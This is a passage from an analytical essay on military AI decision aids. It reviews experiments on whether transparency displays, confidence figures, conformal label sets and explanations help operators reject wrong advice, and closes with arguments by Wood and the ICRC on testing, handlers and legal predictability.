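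Later experiments have mostly confirmed the gain in accepting good advice, but not the gain in rejecting bad advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students were given 200 missions each. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A recommender was right 75 percent of the time. The simpler display showed how much weight the recommender gave to each factor, and the fuller one added graphs of its calculations and projected results.

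Students accepted correct advice about 91 percent of the time with the fuller display and about 86 percent with the simpler one. They rejected wrong advice 73 percent of the time with the fuller display and 72 percent with the simpler one. Overall, they made about 86.5 correct decisions per 100 missions with the fuller display, compared with 82.5. They also decided about a second faster and reported less workload. But the students had chosen correctly in about 83 percent of unaided practice missions, so the recommender with the simpler display seems to have helped very little. This comparison is loose because the practice missions came first and the students may have improved.

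The errors were visible on the fuller display. When the recommender overlooked a patch of bad weather, for example, its graph lacked the weather symbol. Students could catch this only by comparing the graph with the map, and many apparently took a tidy graph as confirmation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Tatasciore and colleagues, likewise found that a fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice overall, though it did help in rounds where they knew the recommender was less reliable. People seem to use the extra information to check for errors mainly when they expect some.

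Other results are worse. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a later experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a fuller display made people less able to tell good advice from bad. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people followed an aid on 71 percent of the trials where it was wrong. An explanation raised their average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they followed wrong advice.

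Meta-analyses of transparency have produced different results. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that another meta-analysis, by Sargent and colleagues, found a large gain in accuracy. The studies used "transparency" to describe very different kinds of information, so an average reveals little about a particular display. A force would have to test its own display, and count how often operators accept good advice separately from how often they reject bad advice.

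### What a confidence figure means

Many displays put a percentage beside each label. The percentage is calibrated if labels shown at 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. If testers check 100 labels shown at 90 percent and find that 72 were right, the display overstates accuracy at that score by 18 points.

Testers need to check many cases to find such a gap. A display that is right 90 percent of the time will still get seven or fewer right in about 7 percent of ten-case samples. But a score of 72 out of 100 is too low to plausibly be due to chance.

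A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap across groups of detections with similar scores:

error = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of detections in group k and N is the total. If the same display also showed 300 detections at 60 percent and 180 were right, that group would have no gap, and the overall error would be 100/400 × 18 = 4.5 points. A supplier could truthfully report 4.5 points even though the display overstates accuracy by 18 points at the score where operators are most likely to act. Buyers should therefore ask for the gap at each score in each kind of terrain.

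Engineers can often correct the percentages without changing the classifier. One method is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to percentages, using the constant that best fits a set of checked images. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before, but the percentages better match how often it is right.

A detector can also meet its specification exactly and still mislead. Suppose it flags 95 percent of targets (its sensitivity) and ignores 95 percent of everything else (its specificity). It scans 10,000 objects, 100 of which are targets.

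| | Targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16 percent. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the same difficulty, since aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and p is the share of objects that are targets. If 10 percent of the objects were targets, about 68 percent of alarms would be right, and if half were, 95 percent would be. A percentage that testers calibrated on a collection with equal numbers of launchers and lorries will be far too high on a road where launchers are rare. The display could instead show how many recent alarms in that area turned out to be real, provided someone checks them.

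A second sensor can help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's, about 78 percent of the objects that both flag will be targets. But two cameras that both respond to churned mud will often make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a target.

Even accurate confidence figures may not improve decisions. About half the students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, which was accurate. When confidence was high, students accepted more of the correct advice (91 against 87 percent) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64 against 74 percent). Overall, they did no better than students who saw no confidence labels.

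That is less surprising than it sounds, because a calibrated label shows how often advice of that kind is wrong, but not which advice is wrong. The label helps if the operator can do better alone on the doubtful cases. If these students had followed the highly confident advice and used their own judgment for the rest, with the 82 percent accuracy they had in practice, they would have made about 86 correct decisions in 100. Students who had the labels and the simpler display made about 83. Training operators in when to rely on their own judgment might therefore help more than the label alone, but the experiment did not include such training.

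Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, in which pilots who saw continual updates of the system's confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

In a simulated ship-collision task, Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates. But participants followed an 87 percent reliable aid more, and steered more safely, after instructions that listed what the aid took into account. The comparison was with an earlier experiment whose aid did not consider the navigation rules, so the new aid might also explain some of the improvement. If the instructions helped, operators can get some of the most useful information before the mission, without it taking up space on the screen.

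### Sets of possible labels

A display can also list every plausible label. Conformal prediction is a way to build this list so that it omits the true label no more often than a stated rate. Suppose a force accepts a 10 percent error rate and has 99 images of known vehicles that the classifier did not train on.

For each image, a tester subtracts the score that the classifier gave the true label from 1, so a large result means the classifier did badly. The tester sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and picks the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of images and α is the error rate. Here the rank is 100 × 0.90 = 90. If the 90th result is 0.80, the display will list every label that scores at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

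The operator sees "launcher or lorry" for a vehicle that scores 0.55 as a launcher, 0.30 as a lorry and 0.15 as a bus, and "launcher" alone for one that scores 0.93 as a launcher. The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because when a new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its result is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 100. The result therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the list includes the true label.

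This guarantee is an average over all vehicles. If only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the lists could omit "launcher" every time it was the right answer and still meet the overall target. Testers can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each vehicle type, but this requires enough images of real launchers. The guarantee also does not ensure that lists with a single label are right 90 percent of the time, although an operator could easily read them that way.

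Drift breaks the guarantee. If the 99 images came from the desert and the unit moves to snow, the true label might reach 0.20 in only 70 percent of cases. The lists would then omit the true label 30 percent of the time, while the display still gave the rate as 10 percent. An enemy can cause the same failure deliberately by introducing new camouflage. Longer lists sometimes reveal the problem, but a network can also give a very high score to a wrong label, which produces a short list that omits the true one. New images with known answers restore the guarantee, but they can be slow to arrive in a war.

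### Warnings about untested conditions

Because drift can make every figure on the display wrong, the operator needs a separate warning when the system leaves its tested conditions. The simplest kind doesn't depend on the network. Software compares the current sensor, altitude, season and terrain with a list from the tests and shows, for example, "snow: not tested". This check can catch only the differences that someone thought to put on the list.

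Another kind compares the network's internal features for a new image with those for its training images, and warns if the distance is too great. This can detect a change that nobody foresaw, but someone has to choose the threshold. If 2 percent of familiar images trigger the warning, an analyst who handles 1,000 of them in a shift gets 20 false warnings and may learn to dismiss the warnings. A higher threshold misses more unfamiliar images. The distance check also misses an unfamiliar vehicle if the network gives it nearly the same features as a familiar one. The National Academies single out this problem for research, particularly for systems that cannot detect their own limits. A force could use the list for the whole mission and the distance check for individual images.

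A third source of warning is the system's recent record. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, propose showing it through small cues in a soldier's headset, because text and dashboards demand too much attention in the field. Their starting point is a simple estimate:

reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + contradicted + uncertain)

A drone with 18 confirmed reports, 4 contradicted and 8 uncertain would score 18/30, or 60 percent. Among the resolved reports, it was right in 18 of 22, or 82 percent. The lower figure is cautious, but it could make a good sensor look poor because nobody had time to check its uncertain reports.

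Wilchek and colleagues also let users choose how quickly the estimate responds to new evidence. This could be useful when a unit receives a new sensor, but two soldiers with different settings would see different reliability figures for the same drone. Displaying the raw counts beside the estimate would show both soldiers the evidence unaffected by their settings.

### Where the data came from, and when

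All these figures measure the model's performance on the data it received, and that data may be out of date, as the intelligence reportedly was before the Minab school strike. The National Academies list missing data, unreliable sensors, conflicting reports and timeliness among the uncertainties that matter to an operator.

The display should show when a sensor or person last observed the fact that the decision depends on. If software refreshed a target's file a minute ago using a photograph from last year, "updated 1 minute ago" would be dangerously misleading. The acceptable age of an observation depends on the fact observed. A lorry moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km after 15 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A bridge usually stays where it is, but its condition can change overnight, and a military building can become a school over several years.

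The source matters because repeated reports can look like independent confirmation. If three intelligence summaries all rely on one intercepted call, an operator who sees three supporting documents will overestimate the evidence. A display that groups reports by original source would show that all three come from the same call. The databases behind the display must then record where each item came from, and recording this is often harder than designing the screen.

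### Asking for the operator's judgment first

In the experiments on hotel reviews and aircraft recognition, people gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, so that researchers could measure reliance. A working display could use the same order as a safeguard. The analyst would see the drone image without boxes or labels and record a judgment before the classifier's label appeared. If the two disagreed, the analyst would look again. An analyst who searches the image unaided may also notice a vehicle that the classifier missed. A display that only lets analysts approve the classifier's boxes does little to encourage that search.

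The evidence for having operators answer before they see the system's advice is limited. The West Point cadets seldom switched to wrong advice, but every participant in that experiment answered first, so it can't show how much the order helped. Committing to an answer may also make people defend it, which would increase algorithm aversion.

Withholding the machine's recommendation altogether would probably be a mistake. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the recommendation from the supporting information in another vehicle-selection task. Participants seemed to scrutinise the information more when they had no recommendation, but the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Showing the recommendation after a short delay might preserve some of that scrutiny.

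This design can work only where operators have enough time for a blind judgment. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could hardly spend half of it on one. An analyst with 500 routine labels in a shift could judge a random 50 before seeing the classifier's labels, which at 30 seconds each would take 25 minutes. Commanders could also use the sample to track how often analysts and the classifier disagree. The rule could apply to every proposed strike. With a system that scores people, the officer would need to see the underlying file without the score. An officer who can't form any view from that file has no independent basis for approving the score.

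### Evidence from the cockpit

Pilots must watch the automation while doing several other jobs, so an extra panel could easily do harm. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, tested such a panel with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators monitored warning lights, tracked a moving circle, answered radio calls and balanced fuel tanks. When a model estimated that they were overloaded, software either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking. In half the sessions, the panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for a takeover.

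Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend hiding it by default, but their data support both only weakly. Aviators' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly with and without the panel. The largest difference was in multitasking efficiency, which the researchers reverse-scored so that high values meant high workload. When the scores are converted back so that high values mean high efficiency, the average was about 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it. Aviators also did better with the panel on questions about what would happen next (0.63 against 0.29), but somewhat worse on questions about the current state of their tasks (0.70 against 0.78).

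How the software took over tasks had a clearer effect. Aviators scored about 0.84 on understanding the current state when they decided whether to accept a takeover, and 0.64 when the software imposed it. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because one question asked which tasks had been automated, and people tend to remember decisions they made themselves.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) studied how pilots divide their attention. Pilots flew in real aircraft through combat manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to be in control, and did other combat tasks at the same time. The experimenters tracked their gaze and head position. With a system designed to calibrate their attention, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. These results are encouraging for the other tasks, but the more important measure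 for safety would be how quickly pilots notice that the autonomy is failing, because a pilot could also get more done by neglecting to watch it.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studied 14 military pilots and 14 novices who directed four uncrewed wingmen against enemy air defences from an F-16 simulator. A tablet combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets. Participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack, and could check the score by opening each aircraft's readings. The scores were accurate in some missions and pointed to decoys in others.

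On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in missions with good or initially good scores and 2.37 in those with bad or initially bad ones. Scielzo and Lin infer that early accuracy anchors trust, because changing the scores partway through a mission made no significant difference. This inference is shaky because, as they describe the mixed missions, three scores of one kind came before two of the other, so the early scores would outweigh the later ones in a mission's average trust even if participants adjusted immediately. The paper's text and its table of conditions also give different orders of good and bad scores for two of the four missions.

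Participants also received a report soon after each decision on whether they had destroyed a real target or correctly dismissed a decoy. That gave them a good reason to trust the accurate scores more. In combat, damage reports may arrive hours later or never, and a pilot who doubts a score could check it only against the wingmen's sensor readings.

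## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

An explanation can be faithful and easy to read without improving its reader's decisions. Researchers who test explanations measure four outcomes, and they often treat a gain in one as a gain in the others. *Understanding* is how well a person can describe or predict what the system does. *Stated trust* is how much trust the person reports on a questionnaire. *Agreement* is how often the person's final decision matches the system's output, and *accuracy* is how often that decision is correct.

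Suppose a classifier labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 64 of the correct labels and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, making 76 correct decisions. With explanations that make every label sound reasonable, the analyst accepts 76 of the correct labels but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones. Agreement with the classifier rises from 72 to 90 percent and the analyst's accuracy from 76 to 82 percent, so the explanations would look like a success in an experiment that reported only these figures. But the analyst now accepts 14 wrong labels instead of 8, and if those are civilian vehicles labelled as launchers, the explanations have made the classifier more dangerous to use.

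Even a gain in accuracy can therefore hide a loss. Greater agreement with the system is weaker evidence of better decisions, and it is the only evidence in the abstract reproduced by Schneier, which reports that Israeli soldiers became less averse to an AI targeting system with explanatory features.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It sought models and decisions that users could understand and "appropriately" trust, as Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. One intended user was an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate activity that software had flagged. Another was an operator who had to know an autonomous system well enough to choose missions for it.

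*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and its evaluator, describes some plans that did not work out. Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, which studied the psychology of explanation, was supposed to produce a computational model of how explanations work but produced only descriptive ones. DARPA had also planned to test the teams' methods on common problems. It let them work in different fields instead, which gave more variety but no direct comparison. Gunning and colleagues conclude that no single kind of explanation suits every user, and that researchers still need better ways to measure whether an explanation works.

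About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, some 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through Amazon's crowd-work site. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the main lessons. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were also more helpful when the AI was wrong. This last lesson would matter most for a targeting system if it held generally, but the slides give no figures for it, and several later experiments have found no such benefit.

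One of the programme's studies shows how much understanding an algorithm can differ from making an accurate diagnosis. Software showed radiologists example images to explain how an algorithm had decided whether a patient had a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. Knowing what an algorithm will conclude can help a person supervise it better, but to protect patients the supervisor also needs to notice when the conclusion is wrong.

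### What explanations add to the advice

Experiments often compare people who receive AI advice and an explanation with people who receive no help, so any benefit from the advice is counted as a benefit of the explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated the two effects by pooling 33 studies of classification tasks.

People given advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They did better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the first effect is about 7 points and the second about 1 point.

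Even the one-point effect is doubtful. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the added effect of explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in the four studies with a high risk of bias it was 0.28. When Haag excluded those four, the average fell to 0.07 and the interval included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the important features, described a counterfactual or showed similar examples. A force's choice between SHAP values and counterfactuals is therefore unlikely to improve decisions much on its own.

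Haag measures overall accuracy, which can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports results for correct and wrong advice separately. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have moved people towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In many such experiments the advice was right more often than not, so agreeing with it more often can raise overall accuracy even if people are no better at judging when it is wrong.

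Results for other remedies are just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments with measures meant to improve reliance, including explanations. The measures helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Intrusion alerts on drones

One recent experiment measured all four outcomes on a task with some military relevance. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on a drone's network. A machine-learning detector had given a verdict on each alert, and the researchers chose 14 alerts with correct verdicts and six with wrong ones. They included some confident but wrong verdicts so that nobody could succeed just by following the confidence score.

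A third of the participants saw only the verdicts. Another third had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, charts of the detector's general behaviour and a tool for testing changes to the data. The rest could ask questions of a language model, which answered in prose using the same evidence. Everyone decided once before using their interface and again afterwards.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
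|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance (switching to a correct verdict) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping a correct answer) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but a person who accepted every verdict would have been right 70 percent of the time, and the group with the language model did barely better than that. A buyer going by the ratings alone would still have picked the language model, because its users rated their explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90) and reported almost the same trust (4.23 against 4.20) and understanding (3.78 against 3.68).

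If each decision was to accept or reject a verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures suggest that people who saw only the verdicts accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct ones and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. With the dashboard they accepted about 13.0 and 4.2, and with the language model about 13.0 and 4.8. The explanations therefore made people accept more correct verdicts but did not help them reject more wrong ones. The fall in self-reliance looks more dramatic because, with only six wrong verdicts, each person had few cases that counted towards it.

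Nguyen and colleagues warn that fluent answers may discourage people from checking the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that the language model was worse than the dashboard. With 19 people in each group, the gap in self-reliance is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the gap in accuracy is smaller still. The first group saw only the detector's verdict, so the other groups may have gained from seeing more data rather than from the explanations.

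The paper calls its participants operators, but the researchers recruited them for their experience with AI, not with drones. The participants reviewed past incidents, and the paper mentions no time limit. Someone who has seconds to decide whether to abort a flight might rely even more on a fluent answer, or might not have time to read it.

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest requiring people to compare the AI's claim with a particular chart before they can confirm a decision. Asking for a first decision was evidently not enough in their study, since everyone gave one. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) also found no evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion reduces over-reliance. Some earlier experiments did find a reduction, so the effect of deciding first may depend on how seriously people take their first answer.

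### Logistics staff and camouflaged targets

An experiment by Pokorny is much closer to the work of a headquarters. The 135 participants were military logistics specialists from France, India, Japan and the United States. They used a prototype that predicted logistics risks with 83.3 percent accuracy from data on trade, defence purchases and armed conflict. Each participant saw SHAP values, counterfactuals or confidence intervals, in a scenario where supply operations were unhindered, degraded or contested by an enemy. The nine combinations averaged 15 participants each.

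How well participants calibrated their trust depended far more on the scenario than on the explanation. The scenario accounted for 52 percent of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The interaction between explanation and scenario accounted for about 14 percent by the same measure, with SHAP values working best in contested scenarios and counterfactuals in permissive ones. The type of explanation had its largest effect on how satisfied participants were with the explanation.

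If this pattern holds up, a planning tool should change its explanations when an enemy starts attacking supply lines. But groups of 15 are small for finding such a pattern, and a staff officer who has learned to read one display might not welcome a different one in a crisis. Pokorny also followed 45 people for 12 weeks and found that trust grew fastest with counterfactual explanations, which is good only if the tool was reliable enough to justify the extra trust.

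The experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none, because every group received one of the three displays. Pokorny also measured decision quality, but the abstract doesn't include the result, how often participants saw a wrong prediction, or how long they had to decide. The prototype was 83.3 percent accurate, so it made mistakes, but participants may have seen few or none of them.

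In *From Transparency to Agency*, a University of Oklahoma study, Hogue had 150 people look for camouflaged objects with one of two AI systems. MURDOC let users interact with its explanations, while FACE was the baseline. People found MURDOC more interactive and engaging, but they did not understand it significantly better, and their trust rose only modestly. Participants generally understood what the systems could do but were only moderately willing to rely on them, which Hogue calls the understanding-trust gap.

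The gap need not be a problem. If a system misses a third of the hidden objects, a person who understands it well should be only moderately willing to rely on it. Distinguishing caution from unjustified distrust would require comparing people's willingness to rely on each system with how often it was right, but the dissertation's abstract includes no accuracy figures. It also doesn't specify whether any participants were soldiers, whether the systems made errors during the tasks or whether time was short.

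The baseline also limits what can be concluded from the result. FACE came out of Hogue's work with US Air Force software engineers, and their organisation's site, AFSC Software, describes FACE as combining camouflage detection with "self-explainable" AI. Hogue's experiment therefore compared more interactive explanations with less interactive ones. The result is evidence against adding controls to a system that already explains itself, at least if the aim is better understanding, but not against explanations in general.

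### Telling people about a model's limits

If explanations tend to make people more accepting of a model's predictions, a warning about the model's weaknesses might counteract that. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with a representative sample of 418 members of the British public. For each of 15 photographs of skin lesions, participants saw the model's score for melanoma, a heat map and a second score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data. They then rated their trust in the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

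Before starting, one group received basic information without examples. A second group saw examples in which the model was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's answer about the same lesion.

The examples had little effect. People warned about the model's fragility differed from the group with the least information in how closely their ratings matched its performance, but only on some of the six performance measures. The warning may not fully explain this difference, because the group that received it also saw examples. Its ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who saw the same examples without the warning.

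Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, as one would expect when participants never found out which predictions were right. An analyst who gets no reports on whether past targets were genuine will likewise not learn when to trust a classifier just by using it for longer.

Ventura and colleagues stress that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they received beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's actual performance, and the introductions added about 3 percent. But much of the 31 percent could simply reflect differences in the model's performance between sets. Even if everyone rated every prediction 70, the gap would be larger for some sets than for others. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

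The participants were neither clinicians nor soldiers. The model raised at least one false alarm and missed at least one melanoma in every set, and the paper mentions no deadline for individual cases. More importantly, participants gave ratings but made no decisions, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about a classifier's weakness in snow would lead an analyst to reject more bad labels. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also strongly correlated (.87 to .93), as scores on Malle and Ullman's subscales tend to be.

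People also need to know the limits of the explanation, which are easy to miss. For example, a chart of how much each reading contributed to an alert does not show whether changing one reading would cancel it. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants had to recognise questions they could not answer from such a chart. They did so about 29 percent of the time without help, 50 percent with a statement of what the chart covered, and 65.7 percent with a conversational tool that combined that statement with additional explanations. Participants understood more, but the drone experiment is a reason not to assume that they would make better decisions. The results do suggest that a language model could do more good by pointing out what the evidence can't show than by summarising it smoothly.

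### The cost of checking

The most promising account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it lets people detect a wrong output with less effort than redoing the task. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, so spelling out the model's reasoning is not enough. Fok adds that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for the small average benefit.

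*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) concludes that over-reliance is partly a choice about where to spend effort. In its experiments, when a task was harder to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn a larger bonus for correct work.

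That choice can be written as a rule. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that the check would expose, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose a classifier is wrong 1 time in 20 and an analyst would spend up to 600 seconds to avoid one error.

| Way of checking | Errors exposed | Worth | Cost |
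|---|---|---|---|
| Search the image again | 90% | 27 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Look at the highlighted launch tube | 80% | 24 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Read a persuasive paragraph | 10% | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |

Only the highlighted tube is worth checking. The paragraph is quicker to read, but it exposes too few errors to justify the effort. If the classifier's error rate falls to 1 in 100, checking the tube is worth only about 5 seconds, and the analyst has reason to stop checking it. A force that considers one wrongly labelled bus a disaster would set L far above 600 seconds, but the analyst will act on the loss they expect themselves. Commanders who reward speed lower L and raise c.

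The results on wrong advice fit this account reasonably well. In the skin-lesion study, members of the public could not tell from a heat map whether a mole was cancerous, so there was little reason to expect better calibration. In the drone experiment, the language model made the evidence easier to absorb, but people who accepted its summary had not checked the detector's verdict. The dashboard gave users material for a check, yet they accepted as many wrong verdicts as people without it. Perhaps checking so many network readings took too much effort, or the charts did not expose the errors. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how long a check took, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

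The cases where explanations helped also fit this pattern. The planning displays that helped operators reject bad recommendations let them compare the agent's reasoning with the commander's intent. Turek describes a DARPA tool for finding classifiers that an attacker has corrupted with a hidden trigger. A person using it could test a suspected trigger directly, and did better than the automated methods available in 2020. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. These were correlations, so people who were already sceptical may have preferred the evidence.

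Detecting camouflaged soldiers would be a sharper test. If a system outlines a supposed soldier under netting, an analyst can zoom in and reject a false alarm in a second or two. If the system misses a soldier, there is no outline to check, and the analyst would have to search the whole image again. So if the benefit of explanations depends on how easily an analyst can check the system's output, they should help with false alarms and do almost nothing for missed targets. An experiment like Hogue's could test this by counting the two errors separately.

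On this account, explanations should help less with plans than with labels. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that the usual grounds for trust are least helpful when AI output concerns the future. Explanations of plans are therefore likely to help most when they separate facts staff can check, such as the state of a bridge, from forecasts they can't.

Anyone who decides after an experiment whether its explanations were easy to check can make almost any result fit the hypothesis. For example, Haag's meta-analysis found that the type of explanation did not matter. That finding is compatible with the task mattering more, but the meta-analysis did not classify tasks by how easily people could verify the answers.

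To test this fairly, researchers could start by timing one group of trained analysts on the unaided task and another group checking the system's outputs with explanations, and recording how many errors each method exposes. They could then predict what a third group would do under different deadlines. If checking an output with its explanation takes 15 seconds and searching the image unaided takes 60, the explanation should help analysts who have 20 seconds per image catch wrong labels. It should do little for analysts who have five seconds, and should matter less to those who have two minutes and a strong reason to search the image themselves than to those who have 20 seconds.

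## Can testing and familiarity replace explanation?

In most experiments, explanations have done little to help people reject wrong outputs, so it is reasonable to ask whether operators need them. Soldiers already trust their lives to engines and missiles that few of them could explain. They learn when to trust this equipment through trials and long use, and they might learn to trust an opaque AI system in the same way.

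### Wood's case for testing and familiarity

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are of limited value to operators. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. For example, an anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a ship's close-in defence gun identifies threats mainly by their speed and heading. Operators need to know when these weapons will work and when they won't, which training can teach. Other weapons contain AI so simple that it is transparent. Opacity may also do little harm where a system has few chances to attack the wrong thing. Wood's example is software that flies fighter jets in dogfights.

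The difficult cases are opaque systems that could easily strike the wrong target. If such a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody will read its explanations during the mission. Wood doubts that explanations before launch would help either, because they would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might detect an object. A complete list would be too long to use, and a short one might omit the condition that matters. Wood's view seems too pessimistic. If engineers can report that the weapon relies heavily on hot exhausts, that is reason enough to keep it away from burning lorries.

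When a person supervises the system, a short explanation may leave out the cause of a mistake, and a full one may take more time than combat allows. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a "check box" and hand the system to people who barely know it.

Wood would rather give each system a handler, as armies do with dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, but its handler can usually predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows what drives dogs in general. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, including one that means Buddy has found food and needs to go on the leash. A stranger couldn't tell them apart, even with a written description of all six.

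In later work, Wood asks that handlers take part in an AI system's training, learn what data it trains on, see its mistakes, and try to trick or "break" it. In the field, they would halt a strike if they judged the system too dangerous to use. After a mission, they would help engineers find faults.

The argument assumes that the force acts in good faith, tests the system widely and sets it to hold fire in uncertain cases, and that the system does not learn during a mission. Even under these conditions, Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. A commander should use one only if it clearly improves matters, chiefly when she would otherwise be too overloaded to judge well and no colleague or transparent system could share the work.

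### The legal case for foreseeable effects

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that the law of war requires people, not machines, to judge whether an attack is lawful. In its view, someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so they must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. If they cannot understand, predict or explain the weapon's output, it says, using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing".

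A weapon of that kind would be indiscriminate by nature, which customary law already prohibits. A weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature can still be used unlawfully in a particular attack. For example, a user might activate it against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could also trigger it. The ICRC (2026) wants a new treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons explicitly. But states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

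In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) says that AI should do what people expect "for intelligible reasons". He gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is very reliable, nobody can know in advance exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what it will find.

Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle. This is a good answer to the tunnel example, where much of the uncertainty is about the tunnels, but a weaker one to the ICRC, whose concerns include whether people can make that kind of prediction. For example, a network trained to recognise launchers may respond to a slightly unusual lorry in a way nobody expected.

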